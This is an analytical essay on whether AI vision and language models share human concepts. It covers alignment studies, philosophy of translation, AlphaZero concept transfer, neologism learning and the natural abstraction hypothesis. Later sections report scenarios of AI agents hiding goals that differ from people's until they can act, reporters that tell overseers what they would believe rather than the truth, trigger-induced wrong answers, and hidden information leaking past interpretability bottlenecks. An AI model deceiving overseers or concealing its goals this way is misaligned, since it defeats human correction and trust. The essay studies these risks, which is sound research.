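*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of pictures) usually raised classification accuracy but reduced agreement with human perception. The study used distorted photographs, so it measured sensitivity to image quality, not whether models group animals together.

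*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into between two and 64 classes. These networks matched the human similarity judgements in THINGS better than any other network in the comparison, although they were not trained on such judgements. But their task did not require them to tell one kind of sparrow from another, so their high score is little evidence of how well they capture finer distinctions.

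People might also want human-like models because their features could be easier to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested this in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by showing people what a feature responds to and asking them to predict where it would activate in a new picture. People consistently found this harder for features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, than for features from models trained on labels.

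*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that better performance did not make features easier to interpret. Agreement with people about fine differences, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict interpretability either. The paper suggests that interpretability depends instead on whether a model organises its features around the same broad categories as people, though a comparison of six models that differ in many ways can't establish this. If so, a method like AligNet, whose largest effect was on coarse judgements, might make features easier to interpret.

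### Human-like vision from learning to learn

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, asked why human similarity judgements have the structure they do. They propose that people must constantly learn new groupings from a few examples, which favours representations that make such learning easy. For example, someone painting an apple might group it with things of the same colour, while someone hungry might group it with other fruit.

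To test this, they trained a network on thousands of small learning problems, each with a hidden rule. They took the rules from features, such as "small animals" and "fabric items", that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from CLIP, a model trained to link pictures with captions. In each problem, the network saw a series of pictures, predicted whether each one fitted the rule, and received the right answer before the next picture. It had to work out the rule as it went along, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

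Demircan and colleagues gave the network each picture as a vector from one of four existing vision models, which they left unchanged. The network first passed each vector through a linear map learned during training. The mapped vectors predicted people's odd-one-out answers better than the original vectors for all four models on THINGS and in all but one comparison on Levels. They also better predicted how people learned hidden category rules and how high-level visual areas of the brain responded. In a task where people learned which of two pictures earned a reward, the map improved predictions for only two of the four models.

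A second network trained on the same rules learned a separate, fixed answer for each rule and never had to work one out from a few examples. Its vectors matched human behaviour less well in most comparisons. Rules based on lower-level features such as textures, or on CLIP's raw activations, also gave worse results.

Demircan and colleagues used no human judgements in this training, but human concepts still influenced it, because the rules came from the features of CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. The experiment therefore shows that learning to learn can bring out human-like structure when the problems already involve concepts people recognise, but not that a system learning from unrelated problems would arrive at the same structure. The linear map could only reweight information already in the original vectors. The study's tests measured resemblance to people, so they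 don't show whether the new vectors are more useful for other tasks.

### Tasks where people do not set the standard

Nearly all this evidence comes from photographs that people can understand, and in most of the tests people also defined the right answers. A model that groups dogs as people do has an obvious advantage in learning the human category "dog". ImageNet-A favours human-like vision even more directly because it consists of pictures on which people beat models. The right answers in counting objects and judging their distance do not depend on human categories, but people are good at both tasks.

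There is less evidence from other areas. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect similar benefits for language, but their experiments cover only vision. The value-learning results of Wynn and colleagues, described earlier, apply to a learner whose similarities were fixed.

None of these experiments tests a task on which models surpass people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths say human representations may not help in protein folding and drug design, and argue that models there should be aligned with the underlying physical or mathematical laws. Their formula can illustrate how matching human judgements might hurt learning if nature takes the place of the human teacher. Suppose a model's similarities among proteins agree with the proteins' real behaviour on 95% of comparisons, while experts' judgements agree on only 70%. Training the model to match the experts exactly would raise the minimum number of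 examples it needs from about 1.4 times to 8.4 times the number needed with perfect agreement.

A developer may be able to get human-like similarities without that drawback. AligNet's teacher is an unchanged model with a separate adjustment on top. A developer could likewise keep a protein model's original vectors for predictions and use an adjusted copy to search for proteins a biologist would consider similar.

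## Concepts that models may have and people lack

A model that predicts how proteins behave better than biologists can may group proteins in ways no biologist would recognise. An alien concept is one that a model uses and people lack, and that people may find hard or impossible to learn. Alien concepts come in three grades:

- Unfamiliar but learnable: people can pick the concept up from examples or an explanation.
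- Expressible only at impractical length: human terms can spell the concept out, but nobody could follow or use the description.
- Untranslatable in principle: no description in human terms captures the concept, however long it is.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) broadly defines a machine concept as any property whose value for an input is some function of the machine, such as "neuron 1383 fires". Under that definition, every machine concept can be translated. A network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so anyone with its weights can write down exactly when neuron 1383 fires. But the formula may have billions of terms. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have this complete description of a network and don't regard it as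 understanding.

Most logically possible categories have no short description. Twenty yes-or-no properties distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of item. A category either includes or excludes each kind, so a full list of its members takes 1,048,576 bits. There are fewer than 2ᴸ descriptions shorter than *L* bits, so fewer than one category in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Learners have little use for arbitrary lists, though, so the important question is whether the categories useful to a model have short descriptions in human terms.

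### Green, grue and natural properties

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date are blue.

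Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", so "green" would be the artificial word to them. Goodman concluded that people rely on "green" because it has a record of use in past predictions. A model with a different history could rely on different categories, and the evidence so far would not show that it was wrong. For example, nothing showed that the classifier was wrong to identify wolves by snow until someone tested it on a wolf on grass.

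W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about translation in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at all three. Quine later suggested that natural selection gave people an inborn sense of similarity that helped their ancestors make predictions. Training also shapes which things a network treats as similar according to how well it predicts, but with different data and tasks.

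David Lewis proposed a solution in 1983 that ranks properties by how natural they are. Any collection of things, however miscellaneous, has a property that only its members share, but Lewis held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities in nature. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of those few. On this view, "green" is more natural than "grue", whatever words a person grew up with.

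If Lewis is right, different minds have a reason to agree on some categories, but his argument gives little support to human categories in particular, since even "bird" would need an enormous definition in terms of fundamental properties such as mass and charge. A model that predicts the world better than people do might get closer to the categories that exist in nature and drop some human ones.

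*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that models are more likely to develop theoretical concepts that people lack than perceptual ones. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while people's concept of a dog has hardly changed. The best way to predict what people will call a dog may be to use the same features they use. The essay also predicts that models will invent concepts for their own activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess. Limits on computation could hold back some new concepts, since working out a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics is wasteful, but a better concept can also reduce the computation a hard problem takes.

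### Davidson's argument

Could a mind have concepts that people cannot translate at all? Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea makes no sense. The argument against total failure of translation runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only if speakers cannot translate one language into the other.
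2. To recognise an untranslatable language as a language, people would need a test that does not depend on translating it.
3. The usual proposals are that a scheme organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet apart from its contents. A language that picked out the same things as ours would be much like ours.
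5. Fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true.
6. People have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation.

An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable", and if step 6 is right, nobody can say what that means. Davidson bases step 6 on the logician Alfred Tarski's work. A theory of truth for German, for example, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

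Sankey (1990) replies in *In defence of untranslatability* that understanding a language does not require translating it. Bilingual people don't translate in their heads, and children learn their first language with no other language to translate it into. Sankey also defends the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who claimed only that small groups of interdefined terms resist translation between theories. A historian can explain in English what "impetus" meant in an older physics, and show that it can't be defined in the terms of Newton's mechanics.

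Thomas Nagel objected that reality may contain things people could never conceive of. He reasoned that someone whose mental age stays at nine cannot grasp some truths that other adults can, so more capable beings might grasp truths that no human could. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this analogy unconvincing because it explains why the view is attractive without answering the reasons against it. Edward's example is a child who knows the rules of chess but can't understand why one player can force checkmate in four moves, even though the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as "king" and "move". People could likewise be unable to grasp a model's concept even if they knew every word in its description, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule that out.

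Matti Eklund goes further in the book *Alien Structure*, which considers a language without nouns, verbs or adjectives. Eklund argues that it would be a miracle if the languages people know included every possible kind of language. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of resources that the other lacks, not just more words. These arguments make untranslatable languages seem possible, but they are not evidence that training would produce one, especially in a network that learns from human text.

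Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail, and his argument does not rule this out. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and people can make sense of the gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it. Davidson denies only that there is a general principle for deciding whether such a gap is a difference in concepts or in beliefs. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. If a model does the same, its developer has a problem either way, because the model will treat some ketches as yawls.

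Step 1 also fits networks poorly. Davidson's interpreter can use only a speaker's words and circumstances, whereas researchers can read a network's activations and change them. They might find a direction in one chess network that helps another network play better, but be unable to express it in English. They would then have evidence of a concept without having translated it. Davidson could answer that the researchers and the networks still share the board, the pieces and the aim of winning. But translation would still have partly failed, and partial failure is enough to support the worry about alien concepts.

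### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be read from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The paper describes this decline as a drift toward alien representations. It could also mean that later layers drop information the network has already used.

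Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with weaker ones it had considered. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ those for a weaker one. A candidate concept is a vector *v* that solves

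minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

The concept is then at least as strong throughout the chosen plan as in the alternative, and the minimisation keeps most entries of *v* at zero. A working version has to exclude the vector of all zeros, which would meet these conditions trivially. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers then put the candidate concepts through two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Early versions learned a concept faster from positions illustrating it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

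To test novelty, the researchers ran human and AlphaZero games through the network and extracted *k* basic directions from the activations for each. They then computed

min ‖*v* − Σ β*ᵢuᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γ*ᵢwᵢ*‖²,

where the *uᵢ* come from human games, the *wᵢ* come from AlphaZero's, and the weights β*ᵢ* and γ*ᵢ* are chosen to fit *v* as closely as possible. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. The researchers kept concepts that scored above zero for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the rest. This is an indirect test of what people know. A plan that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to play could pass it.

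Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts that nobody explained to them in words. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles before solving new ones based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
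| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

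The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw other AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from players looking harder for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players who routinely look for unobvious ideas are less likely to be primed in this way.

The concepts seem to be unusual combinations of familiar ones. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then to that square. The advanced pawn left the black king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players have words for every part of this plan, although one grandmaster said an idea in another puzzle illustrating the same concept was "not natural". The study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show what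 share they can learn, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidates before any person saw them.

### Hard to find but easy to learn

Go provides similar evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research showing that human players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, introduced unconventional strategies.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how such a strategy spreads. The 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. Participants played in groups of eight over five generations, and from the second generation on, each could watch a player from the previous generation.

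In the 15 all-human groups, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. Another 15 groups had three machine players in the first generation. All 15 picked up the strategy, and nine still had it in the last generation. In each generation that learned from others, about 30% to 50% of the people in these groups described it in their own words. "Accept early losses" uses only familiar concepts, so the difficulty was in discovering it. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, whose success at predicting protein shapes has not given people new intuitions about proteins.

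People need an explanation as well as examples to learn some concepts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples. A program inferred it and wrote a definition, which people could then apply to new cases. AlphaZero produces no such definitions, so the grandmasters may have had a harder task than the people in this experiment.

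In mathematics, a correct machine-made proof is not evidence of a new concept, because it may consist entirely of familiar notions in an arrangement nobody had tried. If a computer has checked the proof, every definition in it can be expanded step by step into terms that people supplied. Any concept in such a proof can therefore be translated, though the expansion may be too long to follow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes testing whether scientists whom an AI has taught can solve problems they could not solve before. By that standard, the machine-made proofs of 2026 contain a new notion if mathematicians can take a definition from one and use it elsewhere.

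### Image features that mean nothing to people

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see. They were studying adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a feature *f* gives each picture *x* a number. The feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every picture. A feature that is useful but not robust predicts the label well on unaltered pictures but can fail once an adversary changes them.

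"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether patterns that people can't see carry real information about what a photograph shows. The researchers made invisible changes to photographs so that a classifier gave each one a new, randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. A photograph that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It was right about 63% of the time, while guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that are also associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

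Later work made these patterns look less like concepts. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example to fill in missing parts of pictures. This suggests that the features are more like shortcuts tied to one kind of training than hidden categories in nature. People are also somewhat sensitive to the patterns. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found in the same year that subtle adversarial changes shifted people's choices slightly in the same direction as the network's.

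These features still show that a pattern can be useful for prediction and mean nothing to the people it concerns. A computer can calculate such a feature exactly from the pixels, so it can be expressed as a formula, but no one could use that formula while looking at a photograph.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for concepts that models and people don't yet share. They argue that calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, while a new word reminds them to check. They also respond to the objection that English can already describe anything, if only at length, by arguing that long descriptions are hard to combine with other ideas. Without the word "house", for example, people would struggle to talk about houseboats. They acknowledge that people would still have to learn what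 a new word means.

Hewitt and colleagues' method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, so that prompts containing the word lead to preferred responses. In two experiments, they taught Gemma, a Google language model, words for two human concepts, keeping to a requested length and variety. Without the word for variety, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, and 100 guesses included a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Adding the word raised that rate sharply.

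The third experiment tried to extract a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers that were "extremely" this word averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scoring, against 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" it. The higher-scoring group tended to be effusive, and the lower-scoring group included refusals. The difference is small, and showing that the new word expresses something English doesn't would require comparing it with the ordinary word "good".

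*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words produced 92% of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. Long descriptions, summarised by a second model, produced 83% of the change, while the best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

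Gemma gave some odd synonyms, such as "lack" for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. This usage is only mildly alien, since anyone can quickly learn that these models treat "lack" as a request for brevity. But a person reading the prompt would not have guessed that meaning, which matters if people are supposed to check instructions that models write for one another.

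The most alien concept in the study was "likely", meaning that a stronger Gemini model would give the response a higher probability than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 28% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt and 67% of the time when given a trained word. A person can define "likely" and still be unable to tell which responses qualify. The test in the agentic interpretability paper would be to have people predict whether new responses qualify. Unless people can do this, a new word may let them steer a model with a concept they do not understand.

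### If an AI's ontology is alien

An ontology is the stock of concepts and variables with which an agent models the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expects its ontology to be utterly unlike ours. John Wentworth disagrees, but reconstructs the resulting argument for disaster in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*:

1. People will build AI agents that pursue goals with far more than human ability. Humanity will have almost no bargaining power over them unless the agents' goals suit human interests.
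2. The agents' ontologies will be so alien that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into them.
3. Developers will therefore be unable to give the agents human values, get them to do what people mean, or read their thoughts reliably.
4. An agent that wants to keep "humans" around will have its own version of that category in mind, and may replace people with something cheaper that fits it.
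5. The agents will realise that their goals differ from people's and will hide this for as long as they need to.
6. Once such an agent acts on the world with enough force, the imperfect translation breaks down and people die.

Wentworth says that step 2 is oversimplified. The more realistic fear, on this view, is that a translation exists but is so long in the agent's internal language that developers would need great precision to instil the concept. This is the impractical-length kind of alienness, which Davidson's argument does not address. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10% to 20%, and would consider 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of disaster if he is. Wentworth's view is closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which most human concepts have reasonably short translations.

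A commenter on the essay would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, but expects larger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. The commenter considers both human values and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, heavily reflective.

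Others reply that an AI has to predict people, and people's behaviour depends on their values. A compact model of human behaviour should therefore include those values, just as knowing the right answer helps someone predict students' mistakes. Another commenter adds that a person could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy. I think this is the strongest answer to step 2, at least for models trained on huge amounts of human writing.

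It doesn't refute step 3, though. A model can represent human values in order to predict people without acting on those values, as the commenter who makes the point about prediction also accepts. The commenter who worries about reflective concepts doubts that training can reliably give an AI any intended goal, even if the AI's ontology contains a fairly short translation of that goal. A shared ontology would remove one obstacle to alignment, but training would still have to make the model act on the intended goal.

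### What the model knows and what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show if a plan is carried out, and people approve the plan if the diamond appears safe in the predicted footage. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might then represent the theft even though the footage looked normal.

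Developers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's activations. They want a direct translator, which converts the information in those activations into human terms. But training might produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and outputs that as its answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and the thief fools them in ten. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developers remove the ten bad labels, the two tie, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. An alien ontology makes the problem worse because the direct translation may get longer as the AI's variables get stranger, while a simulation of a person need only be as complicated as the person.

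Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies. One was to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person may be slow, but this could fail because direct translation might be even slower. They could also describe a case in which each of the other remedies failed. These were worst cases, and they do not claim that ordinary training would produce them.

Experiments give some grounds for optimism. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes fitted to truthful contexts still recovered most of the models' knowledge of the right answers when the prompt included "Bob". Knowledge that a linear probe can read has a practical advantage, because the probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself. But a language model may already represent what people would believe,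 and a probe could find that instead. The questions in this experiment also had answers in ordinary human terms, so it tested whether researchers can recover hidden knowledge, not whether they can translate concepts that people lack.

### Removing alien concepts or hiding them

Training a model to match human similarity judgements would not restrict it to human concepts. Suppose a model gives each item two numbers, one for a human concept and one for an alien concept. Training could divide the second number by 100, and the distances between items would then follow the human concept almost perfectly. A later layer could still multiply the second number by 100 and use the alien concept as before. The adjustment to AligNet's teacher model has the same limitation. It is a linear map, so unless it collapses some directions completely, everything readable from the original vectors stays readable.

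Concept bottleneck models must base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen, but Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that extra information can leak through the bottleneck when the model gives each concept a score instead of a yes or no. For the concept "has feathers", a person would read both 0.93 and 0.91 as a yes, but the difference can give the rest of the model other information. Such a model is harder to monitor than one whose features are obviously strange, because its labels make it look fully explained.

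Yes-or-no answers close off that route, but the model's performance will fall if the alien concept was useful and the listed concepts cannot replace it. So if a model appears to use only human concepts and still outperforms every expert, its advantage may come from concepts that the training failed to remove. It may also come from faster calculation, which Schut and colleagues list among the possible sources of superhuman ability. Erasing everything except the human concepts from the model's activations and measuring how much of the advantage remains would help distinguish the two explanations.

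## The natural abstraction hypothesis

The number of alien concepts in a capable model may depend largely on the world it learns about. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, learning about that world will lead the model to many of the concepts people already use.

### Three claims

Wentworth set out a research plan in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which divides the hypothesis into three claims:

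- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth makes the same point about a water bottle. Six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

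Noise and chaos wipe out most of the other details. Wentworth estimates that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. An error of a billionth of a turn would therefore grow to about a full turn after 30 collisions. If the balls bounce without friction, their total energy stays the same, so it remains useful for prediction long after their directions are unknowable.

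Wentworth's "telephone theorem" describes what information survives as it passes along a chain of systems. Suppose each system in a chain *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂, … is influenced only by the one before it. The information that later systems carry about *X*₀ can never increase along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever remains then passes from one system to the next almost perfectly. For example, if people in a line pass on a yes or no and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, the answer after ten steps is right only 55% of the time. It then carries less than 0.01 bits about the original, compared with one bit if nobody makes a mistake.

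The theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is simple. It also describes the limit of infinite distance, but most human concepts matter at closer range. A gear's rotation matters to someone beside the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. Which information survives may also depend on direction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines a house that broadcasts *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another, and Wentworth accepts that the two directions may give different abstractions.

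The hypothesis can hold even if some minds lack some concepts. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they can learn one quickly when it snows. However, the useful summaries must be fairly distinct. If tracking a gear's speed multiplied by its temperature were as useful as tracking either alone, there would be endless similar mixtures to choose from, and two minds would have little reason to pick the same one.

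Wentworth cites how quickly children learn words as evidence for human-compatibility. Pictures can be categorized in so many ways that a learner with no prior expectations would need a label for almost every picture, but a child can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Children must therefore expect words to refer to certain kinds of thing. But people have similar brains, so their shared expectations are weaker evidence about very different minds.

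### Human values and the things people value

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees but doesn't mark where one tree ends and the next begins. A system can therefore predict perfectly without a simple representation of "tree". Wentworth expects real networks to have one because they can't pass every molecular detail from one part of a calculation to another. A mind with vastly more computing power might not need the concept.

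Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will develop a simple representation of human values. If one does, Wentworth gives a 10% to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would make it act on those values. The feedback is only a proxy for what people value, so the system might learn to predict the feedback instead. Wentworth puts the chance of success by this route at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Even someone who thinks the hypothesis is probably true can therefore expect this route to alignment to fail.

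The essay acknowledges that values, unlike trees, are not objects but properties of people, as branching patterns are properties of trees. Wentworth later distinguished more sharply between values and their inputs, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth explained that the 70% estimate had referred to these inputs and raised it to at least 85%, but was less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, partly because they vary between cultures.

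This matters for concepts such as "fair" and "cruel". A model might find the concept "person" because people are distinct objects that affect much of what happens around them. It doesn't follow that the model will find a particular community's standard for treating people fairly.

### When one agent's concept must be translatable

Two models can make identical predictions but have quite different internal structures, a problem associated with Quine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem in *Natural Latents* and ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's variables.

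Suppose a person and an AI both model two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two views of a painted surface, and agree on the probability of every combination of views. Each explains the connection between the views with a latent variable, which they infer rather than observe. The person's latent variable may still differ from the AI's.

A latent variable *L* satisfies mediation if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *L* is known:

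P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) P(*X*₂ | *L*).

In other words, *L* explains everything the two views have in common. A variable *M* satisfies redundancy if either view alone determines it, so that *M* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The central theorem is that if *L* satisfies mediation and *M* satisfies redundancy, then *L* determines *M*. Once *L* is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so anything computed from *X*₁ is independent of anything computed from *X*₂. But *M* can be computed from either, so *M* must be independent of itself. For every possible value *m*,

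P(*M* = *m* | *L*) = P(*M* = *m* and *M* = *m* | *L*) = P(*M* = *m* | *L*)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so *L* leaves no doubt about the value of *M*.

Translatability follows, because if the person's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable the AI uses that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if the person's variable satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of any such AI variable, it is natural. The AI could use *X*₁ as its latent variable, because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. It could equally use *X*₂. The person's variable must therefore be computable from each view alone.

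The same proof shows that redundancy is enough to guarantee that a single concept can be translated. Adding mediation gives a result closer to agreement between minds, because if two agents each have a natural latent for the same pair of observables, each latent determines the other. The two latents are therefore the same variable under different labels.

### A coin and a box of gas

The theorem also holds approximately. Once *L* is known, the remaining uncertainty about *M*, in bits, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

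Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. All biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. Let *L* be the bias and *M* the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches are independent once *L* is known, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but may not if the bias is close to one half. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about *M*, which is the redundancy error.

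The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. In this case, a more careful argument lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is still far from a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information because both depend on the bias, and the median leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. Anyone who models the bias can translate "mostly heads" almost perfectly, but the concept doesn't fully summarize what the batches share.

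The coin's bias explains everything the batches of flips share, but 1,000 flips can't reveal it exactly. If someone records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the bias falls in, each batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the right tenth, and about one bit of the information the batches share remains unexplained. Narrower intervals reduce the unexplained part but make the right interval harder to identify. A continuous quantity may therefore be only approximately a natural abstraction.

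Temperature is a better example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, and each contains so many particles that either one is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, chaos makes the detailed motions in one chunk almost useless for predicting those in the other. Temperature therefore comes close to satisfying both conditions. But people divide temperature into "hot" and "cold" according to their needs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one dividing line over another.

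### From "green" to "fair"

The theorem implies little about a word like "green", as the painted surface shows. Suppose the surface has one of 16 equally likely hues, each view reveals the hue exactly, and the views otherwise differ only through unrelated glare and shadow. The two views then share four bits of information. Hue is a natural latent because it satisfies both redundancy, since either view reveals it, and mediation, since the views have nothing else in common.

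If "green" covers four of the 16 hues, either view is enough to tell whether the surface is green. Knowing this removes only 0.81 of the four bits the views share. The other 3.19 remain because both views also show the exact hue, so "green" fails mediation. Any AI whose latent variable explains what the two views share must still be able to express "green". If speakers are evenly split over two borderline hues, the remaining uncertainty about the word averages only 0.125 bits.

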